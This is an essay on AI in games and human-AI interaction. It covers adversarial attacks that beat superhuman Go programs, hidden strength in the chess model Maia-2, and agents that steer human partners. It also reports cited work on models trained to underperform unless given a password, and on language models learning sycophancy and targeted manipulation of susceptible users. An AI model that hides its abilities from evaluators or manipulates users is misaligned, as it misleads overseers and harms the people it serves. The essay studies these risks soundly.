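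Players improved mainly by making fewer and smaller mistakes. The researchers counted an error whenever a player's winning chance fell by at least 10 points from one of their moves to the next. Errors fell by between 0.15 and 0.5 a game, and the worst mistake in a game lowered the player's winning chance by 4 to 7 points less than before. Professionals can't consult a program during a game, so these figures measure what they learned, which most of the experiments on advice don't.

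The gain was largest early in the game and among younger players. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, uses 749,190 moves and again finds the greatest improvement in the early stages. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025), the University at Albany's account of the study, adds that players at every skill level improved and that the weaker ones, who were still full-time professionals, improved most. The researchers attribute the age difference to young people's openness to new technology and ability to use it, but young professionals may also have been improving faster for other reasons.

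Shin and colleagues had no group of professionals without access to the programs, so they had to compare play before and after the release. The long flat period they found before the release makes a coincidence unlikely. A harder problem is that they used a Go program to rate people who had learned from Go programs. Its ratings are probably reliable in ordinary positions, since such programs beat everyone. But if the programs share a blind spot, people who copy the resulting mistakes will not be rated lower for them.

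### Everyone learns the same openings

A game of Go usually starts in the corners, where players have developed standard sequences, called joseki, over centuries. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. They found 80,952 different patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

For most of that period, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of all those played. After Leela's release, their share rose to 37%. The most common pattern of the AI period had rarely appeared before, but soon made up 18.7%.

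The researchers also squared each pattern's share and added the results, a common measure of how concentrated a market is. If $N$ patterns were equally popular, the sum would be $1/N$. The measure rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

Professionals started to play more novel games and more uniform openings at the same time. Both can happen together because a pattern that breaks with history can become the new standard within a year. A game can also be new as a whole when every corner is familiar. With only ten patterns to choose from in each corner, there are 10,000 ways to fill the four corners, before counting the order of the moves.

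The best players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that a program shows which move is better without explaining why, so only very good players can work out how to follow it up. Weaker professionals still made larger gains in move quality, since they had more mistakes to remove.

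The popular new patterns give the two players more even chances than the old ones did, so some of the lost variety was inferior moves. Professionals now also spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation is less useful. Players who valued the opening as a place for personal style lose the most. Shin and colleagues quote Lee, who had just lost the match, as saying that AlphaGo "made me question human creativity" and showed him that he had to study more. His account supports both sides, since he describes losing confidence in what he knew and gaining a reason to improve.

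### A change that began before AlphaGo

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied whether players also handle more complicated positions than before. The researchers treat each group of stones and each contested area as a unit. To measure how much the units depend on each other, they add a stone at a random point and use KataGo to estimate how control of each unit shifts. Two units get a strong link if control of them tends to shift together, in the same or opposite directions.

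The researchers measure a position's tension by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when many units depend on one another. For four units with links of strength $w$, the tension is $w$ if the units form two separate pairs and $3w$ if each unit is linked to all the others. In the second case, a single move can affect the whole board.

In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than in the past. After 2016, tension in professional games was close to that of Leela Zero, a strong self-play program, though Leela Zero's was slightly higher in the middle of the game.

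The title's claim that AI taught people to do this is only partly convincing. The rise started eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were far weaker than professionals, who are unlikely to have learned from them. Shin and colleagues also found that play in the first 60 moves hardly improved during those years. Something else may have made professional games more complicated before 2016, and strong AI may then have pushed them further in the same direction.

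Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games because beginners start fights they can't resolve, so higher tension doesn't in itself mean better play. The mixed group of programs in the study plays farther from the previous move and closer to the edge than people do. Professionals have not copied these habits, the programs' simplest. Since 2016, people have instead played slightly closer to the previous move and farther from the edge.

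### Playing the machine or studying its analysis

Professionals can use the same program as an opponent or as an analyst. A player who loses to it learns that something went wrong somewhere in a long game. The player can learn far more in the same time by having the program analyse the game, because it gives a winning chance for every move and shows what it would have played instead.

Choi and colleagues report that professionals came to rely heavily on programs for this kind of assessment. Players now play the opening better and faster, which also suggests that they study it before the game. Their better moves in unfamiliar middle-game positions could have come from either practice games or analysis, since both can improve a player's judgement.

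The Go studies can't separate the effect of playing against programs from that of studying their analysis, because their data show when the programs became available but not how each professional used them. The researchers whom Treacy quotes compare the effect to that of chess computers. But the two cases may differ, because a chess computer could give someone with no strong players nearby an opponent at any hour, while Go professionals already have one another. Researchers could test whether play or study matters more by having some players only play against a program and others only study its analysis for the same amount of time, then testing both groups against people.

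### Finding the pattern in a fixed opponent

Repeated play can also help people find an opponent's weaknesses. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot throws rock half the time, like the person in the earlier example. In 72 rounds it throws rock about 36 times, while a player choosing uniformly at random would average 24, with a standard deviation of 4. A person who counts the throws can then be fairly sure of the bias. If they play paper for the rest of a 300-round match, they can expect to finish about 57 points ahead, provided the bot never changes its strategy.

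Suppose the bot repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order forever. Someone who only counts its throws will find a third of each and conclude that it has no weakness. Watching the order reveals the pattern in a few rounds, because a random player would follow it for nine steps in a row only once in about 20,000 attempts. A player who notices this can then win every round. So people can miss a weakness for a long time if they look for the wrong kind of pattern.

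### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for mistakes in KataGo, which Go enthusiasts and professionals had used for years. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the attacker learned, unlike in self-play. It could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the numbers inside the network. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

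The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. These wins arguably relied on a technicality of the rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, after which the attack never worked, and trained a new attacker.

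The new attacker exploited a mistake in KataGo's play itself. It got KataGo to build a group that formed a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Searching more before each move helped KataGo surprisingly little against the attacker. A Go program's search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations it examines before a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97% of the games. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

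The attacker was poor at Go and lost to amateurs, yet it could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals. A single rating can't represent this rock-paper-scissors relationship. The attack also proves that KataGo was far from an equilibrium policy, despite its huge amount of self-play.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, then learned the method from the attacker's game records. The Financial Times described him as an American player one level below the top amateur ranking. He set up a small group for the program to surround, loosely encircled the surrounding stones, and closed in before the program defended them. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

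Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. Under the Elo formula, that score implies he was about 460 points stronger than the bot, though he was far weaker against anyone who didn't share its blind spot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He had learned the attack by studying a machine's games and adopting its strategy, as the professionals had done with their openings.

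Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without training against either program, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those figures are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People who adapted the method did much better, and players have since used it to beat several other leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore practise on an open program and use the same method against a closed one.

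### Defences that stopped only the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with ring-shaped groups as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. After several months of this training, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

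Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: KataGo's continued training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind much of this work, also gives the figure for the December 2023 version at the higher search level.

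| Program under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures show that none of the defences removed the weakness, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the attackers had different amounts of training.

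In the repeated rounds, an attacker learned to beat the program, then the program learned to beat the attacker. With enough search, the program usually beat every attack it had already met, including the earliest ones. But the last attacker found another kind of ring, using 26% as much computing as the program's training. A separate attacker, using less than 5% as much computing as the program's training, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made the program harder to beat when it could search for longer.

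To a person, the different rings look much alike and call for the same defence, which an amateur can easily learn. The program apparently learned to recognize particular shapes without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. An attack on this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

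KataGo's developer had suggested that the flaw came from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail on large groups. The transformer has no such built-in limit and still lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake both sides make.

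The defences made attacks harder to carry out, which matters if the attackers are people. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a win by Pelrine over the December 2023 version, but that program used only a single visit to choose each move. Such attacks need more precision as the program searches more, and most people would find them hard to learn. A club player is therefore less likely to beat a recent KataGo than someone with a few weeks of computing time.

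### An opponent that repairs itself

KataGo stayed fixed while its attackers practised, but Libratus, a program that beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker, was updated during its match. According to Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, it computed new responses between sessions of the 120,000-hand match, concentrating on the bet sizes that its opponents had used most. In no-limit poker a player can bet almost any amount, so a program can't prepare separately for each one. Professionals who find an amount that the program handles badly will naturally use it again, but repeated use also makes that amount a priority for repair.

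Lyu and Xu work out how hard this makes life for someone who is looking for a weakness. Suppose a player wants a strategy that wins with probability at least $q$. One candidate starts out better than that by a margin $\Delta$, and the player will accept a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of choosing a strategy that has already dropped below the target. If the opponent can repair itself at any time, the number of practice games must be of the order of

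$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}$$

With a target of 60%, a margin of 10 points and a tolerance of 5%, this gives 480 games, ignoring a constant factor. The comparable figure is about 72 against an opponent known never to change. The weakness also has to last through the practice. If it shrinks by much more than 0.02 points a game, it may be gone before the player can be confident about it. The player must also stop practising at a random moment, because an opponent who could predict when would fix the weakness just before the game that counts.

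This is a worst case, since a real opponent doesn't know exactly what to repair or when. But it explains why a program that changes between sessions is much harder to exploit than a fixed one. For Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence that updates the program while an attacker is still learning.

Libratus's success doesn't prove that such repairs would work in Go. When a poker program handles a bet size badly, the gap is easy to describe, and the program can fill it by computing a response. Ring-shaped groups in Go come in endless variations, and programs trained on some of them remained vulnerable to others. Libratus also faced people, who can play far fewer hands than an automated attacker. Opponents can also mislead a program that learns from them, much as players can lose on purpose to get an easier opponent.

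### Average strength and the worst case

The Go attack matters for safety because a system can have excellent average results even when there is a reliable way to make it fail. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but loses 90% against those who know a certain trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, the program still wins about 99.8% of its games, and the weakness isn't noticeable in the average. If the trick spreads to one opponent in five, the same program wins only about 82%.

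When users of a public system try unusual things, they collectively search for its weaknesses, even if none of them means any harm. People also remember what worked before. When the professional Ryan Li tested the transformer-based Go program, he chose a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the new program seemed to have the same weakness, which KataGo's developer had removed from KataGo by training it on specially built positions.

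KataGo's history also shows the limits of that search. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring in the years of public use before their study. Once the method was public, people learned it quickly, and online players found further versions, which the developer added to the training. A long record without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from someone who searches deliberately, and it is no evidence once one person has succeeded. Developers can run such a search before release, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a different attacker would also fail.

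### Is this peculiar to Go?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A large group of stones can depend on a detail on the other side of the board, and a single misjudged capture can lose a game that was otherwise won. In a game without such sudden reversals, a similar blind spot might do much less damage. Programs trained by other methods might also have fewer blind spots, and the researchers point to the methods that succeeded in poker and in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and to training against a varied population of opponents.

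A reliable system should be easy to build for Go. The programs are far stronger than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and training already consists of games against an opponent playing to win. Most systems outside games have none of these advantages. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to defeat simulated humanoid robots trained by self-play, but those robots were not superhuman, so their failures were less surprising.

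Image classifiers and language models also fail when someone chooses the input to make them fail. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against one attack and others soon get round it with a different one. The repeated rounds in Go follow the same pattern, although someone who attacks an image classifier can often alter the picture directly, while the Go attacker only plays against its victim.

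The ring is peculiar to Go, but KataGo alone is enough to show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make errors an amateur would avoid. The Go experiments can't show how common or damaging such errors are in other superhuman systems.

### Whether friendly play is easier to exploit

AI partners and sparring opponents are often better when people can predict them. Whether people can also exploit that predictability depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who works out a player's pattern can beat that player. In chess or Go, where both players see the whole board, being predictable is a weakness only if the predictable moves include mistakes.

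A human-like program makes mistakes by design. Varying its moves as people do makes it more human and also makes its mistakes harder to exploit repeatedly. Suppose a player finds a trap that works only if a chess program gives five particular replies, each of which people choose 60% of the time. A program that always plays the most popular move falls into the trap every time, while one that varies its replies as people do gives all five only about 8% of the time.

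People can exploit a cooperative program even when it makes no mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person who knows that a partner will always cooperate earns more by defecting. In Honor of Kings, a player who wants personal glory more than a win can exploit an AI teammate that leaves every weakened enemy to them. This is not a problem if the designer wanted the person to have that choice, but it matters when the result also affects other people.

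KataGo is strong evidence that a system can be easy to exploit even if it doesn't play like a human. People find much of its play hard to predict, yet it lost to a trick that an amateur would see through. More exposure to human play might even have removed this flaw. The Go experiments don't test that, because they varied the network, the training positions and the amount of search, but not how human-like the program was. A direct test would train the same attacker for the same time against a human-like program and an ordinary engine of equal strength, then compare how often it beat each.

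## Hidden strength, influence and reliance

KataGo's excellent record hid a weakness. A program's record can also understate its ability, because a program set to play badly may be able to play much better.

### A weak setting on a strong network

The human-like chess model Maia-2 may leave a queen to be captured at its lowest rating setting but save it at its highest, using the same weights. The low setting may remove the information that the queen is under attack, or the network may still have that information and predict the blunder anyway because a beginner would play it.

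In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but plays the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They then varied only the rating input and examined the network's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that it computes for each position.

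The researchers read this state with probes, which are very simple classifiers that use the internal numbers to predict whether something is true of the position, such as whether a rook is under threat. They trained probes for 172 concepts, including control of particular squares, king safety and common tactics. On average the probes were right about 96% of the time, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 skill settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others with a modest loss of accuracy. So the beginner setting does not remove the information that a piece is in danger.

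But a probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the weak settings could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts that had enough positions. In another experiment, they amplified the internal features most associated with the relevant concept, without any retraining. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions kept out of training.

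| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying randomly chosen features raised the lowest figure to only 16.3%, so the gain in the middle column comes from which features were amplified, not from disturbing the network.

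Retraining the output layer could have taught the network something new, because that layer holds 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters, or nearly 2 million numbers. The best evidence against this comes from another experiment, in which the researchers trained the new layer only on internal states from the highest setting. At the lowest settings, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time. Its training included no beginner-level states, so it can't have learned a special correction for them. The good move must have been nearly as easy to read from the weak states as from the strong ones.

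The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 solves at higher settings and fails at the lowest, so 14.4% and 82.8% don't measure how often the original and repaired beginner-level models would find the best move in an ordinary game. Each new layer is also specialized for one concept. On positions that depended on a different concept, it did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest settings. Nobody has used this method to turn the beginner setting into a single strong player. A low setting might also still lose information about long plans, which the probes didn't measure because the 172 concepts describe only the current board.

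Maia-2 is trained to predict human moves, including mistakes, so at a beginner's rating the blunder is the correct prediction. Jiao and colleagues say their results don't establish deliberate concealment or show that language models work the same way.

### What a weak result can tell an evaluator

The study does show that poor behaviour under one condition is weak evidence of what a system can do under another. An evaluator who knows about Maia-2's rating input can easily turn it up, but other systems may have no labelled control. A language model's behaviour can depend on its instructions or assigned role, and Jiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would have recorded the weaker performance as the model's limit.

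Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend testing a system under varied conditions and checking whether small interventions bring out better performance. As with attacks on Go programs, only a success is conclusive, because when one intervention fails, a different one might still work.

The best reply to this worry is that "hidden ability" can mean very little in practice. With enough examples and retraining, a great many networks will learn skills that nobody would say they had beforehand. It matters how much outside help the system needs and who can supply it. A person playing Maia-2 on a website can't retrain its output layer, but someone with a copy of the network can. A studio that wants an easy opponent has no reason to care about this, but a developer who relies on a weak setting to keep a dangerous skill from users should care a good deal, because the setting masks the skill without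 removing it.

Hidden strength can also mislead teachers who test a chess course on a simulated beginner. The simulation makes a beginner's mistakes but may still hold information that a real beginner lacks, so a lesson that corrects the simulation may not help a child. The same information is useful in a tutor, because a program that can play the beginner's move and also find the better one is well placed to explain the difference.

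### Learning to steer a partner

Most of the cooperative agents described earlier adapt to what people do. An agent can also raise its reward by changing what people do, as *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) showed in Overcooked. Its agent learned only from recordings of people playing together, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

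In one task, a soup earned double if the human delivered it, although the people in the recordings had not been playing for that bonus. The agent got the person to deliver the soup by putting a plate on the counter next to them and leaving to fetch ingredients. The person then dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this, but some players had put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be close.

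The agent could join these pieces because of how it estimates value. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, it learns a number that satisfies, roughly,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Value therefore spreads backwards through the recordings. If a delivery by the human is valuable, then so is a human holding a plate, then a plate within the human's reach, and finally the act of putting it there. Suppose the agent can deliver a soup itself for 20 points, and a person who finds a plate nearby delivers it for 40 points 60% of the time. Placing the plate is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, so the agent does that instead. The method also lowers its estimates for actions that hardly appear in the recordings, because the agent has no way to check them.

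In a second task, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The agent learned to block a partner heading for the onions and to step aside once the partner turned towards the tomatoes. It did this by continually estimating the partner's strategy from their recent moves. The researchers wanted the effect to last, so that a partner who had been blocked often enough would stop going for onions even when the way was clear.

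Ten people tested the agents and scored more with them than with agents that imitated the recordings or with Fictitious Co-Play. To check whether the new agents were simply better cooks, Hong and colleagues paired every agent in the tomato task with a scripted cook that takes onions whatever happens. All the agents then did about equally well, which is good evidence that the advantage came from people changing their behaviour. Scores were also much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots, so some of the rise would happen anyway.

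A study of ten people in a toy kitchen can't show how strong such influence would be elsewhere. But the mechanism requires a reward that depends on what a person does and some record of how people respond, not a plan to manipulate or an example of manipulation to copy. Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence "a double-edged sword" because an agent with the wrong objective would use the same method to steer people towards the wrong thing.

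### Matching players so that they stay

A matchmaking system can influence players through its choice of opponents, without changing the game itself. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, studied this with data from a game by Electronic Arts, where several of them worked. Their system pairs players so that as few as possible stop playing, whereas ordinary matchmaking pairs players of similar skill.

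People's decisions to stop playing depend on their recent results. In the game studied, the share of players who stopped for at least a week after a match varied as follows, with the latest result listed last.

| Last three results | Stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

For each possible pair, the system predicts how likely each result is, using ratings, and how likely each player is to stop after it. The cost of pairing players $i$ and $j$ is

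$$\sum_{o} P(o)\,\big[c_i(o) + c_j(\bar{o})\big]$$

where $o$ is the result for player $i$, $\bar{o}$ is the same result from the other side, and $c$ is the chance that the player stops. An algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a player who has just lost twice could be matched with one who has just won twice. If the first player wins, the two players' chances of stopping add up to about 2.7% + 4.9% = 7.6%. If the second wins, they add up to 5.1% + 3.7% = 8.8%. Ignoring draws, the total averages 8.2% for an even match and 7.8% for a match that the player on the losing streak has an 80% chance of winning. So the system chooses the uneven match. It gives the player who has been losing a weaker opponent and the player who has been winning a stronger one, without telling either.

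This reasoning assumes that the table shows cause and effect. People who lose three matches in a row may also be newer or less keen, so an arranged win might do less to keep them playing than you would expect from the figures.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, with models fitted to 36.9 million matches. A simulated player counted as staying if they played again within eight hours. For waiting pools of 200 to 500 players, the system kept about 0.7% more players per round than equal-skill matching did. In a pool of 100 it kept about 1.2% fewer, which the researchers attribute to chance and the small choice of opponents. They also calculate that 0.7% a round would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, but that figure means very little because only about 52% of players stayed after each simulated round, which would leave about two in a million after 20.

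The objective matters more here than the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues point out that a studio could replace the chance of stopping with playing time or spending without changing the rest of the system. The calculation doesn't measure whether players enjoyed the match.

### Flattery from approval

Chat assistants show a similar problem, because developers often train them on people's reactions to their answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, routine evaluations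 had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

Controlled experiments suggest that people's approval is a poor safeguard. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who trains on such ratings will get more flattery.

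In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. The harm would barely have shown in an average over all users. Simulated users respond more predictably than people do, so the experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does.

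Developers need some way to learn which answers help, and users know things about their own needs that no expert does, so dropping user feedback altogether would probably make assistants worse. But a rating given right after an answer records how the answer felt, and it may take months to find out whether the advice was good.

### Would the player endorse it?

Influence isn't objectionable in itself, because all teaching is influence. We can separate many of the good cases from the bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse the influence if told what the system does and what it is rewarded for.

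Most players would accept the plate on the counter, since it makes the shared task easier and they can ignore it. They would be less likely to accept the agent blocking their way to the onions. A player who learned that tomato soups earn double might forgive it, but would reasonably ask why the agent didn't tell them. In this version of Overcooked, the agent can't talk. Players would disagree about arranged matches. Someone who has lost three times may be glad of an easier game, while someone on a winning streak may resent a hard opponent chosen to keep a stranger playing. If the system chose the match to raise the player's spending, few would agree. The participants in Cheng's experiments liked the flattery, but they had come for advice on a conflict, and few of them would probably agree to advice tuned for their approval.

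One problem with this test is that telling people about a hidden adjustment can spoil it, even if they would have endorsed it. An example is a horror game that quietly leaves more ammunition for a struggling player. A designer can avoid this by asking once, in general terms, before the game starts. A worse problem is that the influence itself can lead people to endorse it. Someone who has played for months under a system built to hold their attention may sincerely defend it, so it is better to ask people who haven't yet been exposed to it. When two people compete, helping one puts the other at a disadvantage, so both have to agree.

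The unlabelled bots in *Interlopers or Catalysts?* were hard to tell from people by design, so players could credit their wins to their own skill. Many beginners would probably accept some easy opponents while they learn the game. But if players gain confidence because they wrongly believe they beat a person, labelling the bots would take away part of the benefit. A studio could tell players that early matches include bots without marking each one. The matches would keep most of their value as practice, and players could discount their wins if they wanted to.

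### Bots in games for money

The question is much easier when money is at stake, and a court has examined it in detail. Skillz and Papaya Gaming run mobile games such as solitaire in which players pay an entry fee and compete for cash. A new platform has too few players to fill its tournaments, and from 2019 to late 2023 Papaya filled them with bots. The bots had usernames and profiles but didn't play, and an algorithm assigned their scores.

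In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al* (Cote, 2025), the judge describes two ways Papaya used bots. "Liquidity" bots filled empty places so that a tournament would finish quickly. "Tailored" bots fixed the result for one person, whose opponents were all bots with scores chosen to make that person win, lose or finish at a given rank. When customers asked, Papaya told them more than 200 times that it used no bots, and it closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions.

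*False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026) reports trial evidence that tailored bots appeared in more than 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of those that Papaya hosted from 2021 to 2024. Over half of its human players entered at least one tournament designed to make them lose. Papaya might also give a player on a losing streak a win to keep them paying for more tournaments. This follows the same logic as the matchmaking example, but with an invented opponent instead of a weaker one.

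The case also comes close to applying the endorsement test. According to dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya*, 66.8% of respondents to a survey submitted for Skillz said they would quit Papaya's games if they learned that some of their opponents were bots. That figure came from one side in a lawsuit, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. The court's reasoning is stronger evidence that the practice depended on people not knowing about it. Papaya argued that the damages should be calculated as if it had kept its bots and described them truthfully. The judge replied that Skillz had proved that no such business could have existed, because payment companies would have refused to serve it and consumers wouldn't have wanted to play against bots.

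Papaya's chief executive, Oriel Bachar, disagrees. In Globes' *Papaya founder fights for the future of his gaming empire*, he calls bots an industry standard that shortens waiting times, says that no law prohibits them, and compares Papaya to market makers, the firms that keep a stock exchange supplied with buyers and sellers. The company also claims to have lost about 40 million dollars in prizes that people won because bots were present. This is a reasonable defence of using liquidity bots, since a player at three in the morning may prefer a labelled bot to an hour's wait, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. It also doesn't justify tailored bots, because a market maker doesn't decide in advance which customer will lose, and somebody else's prize doesn't compensate a person who paid to enter a contest of skill and lost a fixed match.

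In April 2026 a jury found Papaya liable for false advertising and set damages at $420 million. In July the judge instead ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in profits. She refused to ban the bots because the case concerned what Papaya had told people, not the use of bots itself. She also refused to make Papaya show players a notice about its past conduct, since the advertising had ended more than two years earlier and many current players might never have seen it.

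The outcome is not final. PocketGamer.biz's *US court restricts Papaya Gaming from moving assets outside the country* (2026) reports that Papaya has appealed without posting a bond for the judgment, which is about $730 million including legal costs. Papaya has also begun insolvency proceedings in Israel, where creditors were due to vote on a repayment plan on 8 November 2026. On 27 October, a bankruptcy court in Delaware restricted transfers out of Papaya's American accounts. According to Firy's *U.S. Federal Court Orders Papaya Gaming to Stop Moving Assets* (2026), a press release from the owner of Skillz, the Israeli stay on collecting the debt expires on 25 November.

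### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI system. They must be told clearly, and no later than the first interaction. The requirement does not apply when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, or to some systems used to detect crime.

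This rule seems to clearly cover a trained opponent that chats with players under a human name. A silent bot in a shooting game is a less certain case, because lawyers could argue about whether it interacts directly with anyone. Papaya's bots, which led to a 719-million-dollar judgment, might not be covered at all, even though a harmless chess partner would be. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, and a program that assigns scores to invented names by a fixed formula may not qualify.

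Article 50 also requires less than the endorsement test does. A player who reads "you are playing an AI" does not learn whether it is trying to win, teach or sell. The article's duty to disclose an AI also does little about matchmaking between people, which involves no artificial opponent. A studio could therefore fully meet the disclosure duty and still run a system that its players would object to if they understood it.

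### Skill after the help is gone

An AI partner can be honest, helpful and welcome, and still leave people worse at the task when they work without it. Professional Go players improved after studying with programs, but they compete without them, so every game tests what they have learned. Many people who use AI at work don't regularly practice working without it.

The evidence that has worried doctors most comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three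 months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before doctors began using the program, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If it reflects a real loss of skill or attention, about 60 in every thousand patients examined without the program miss a diagnosis they would have received before doctors started using it.

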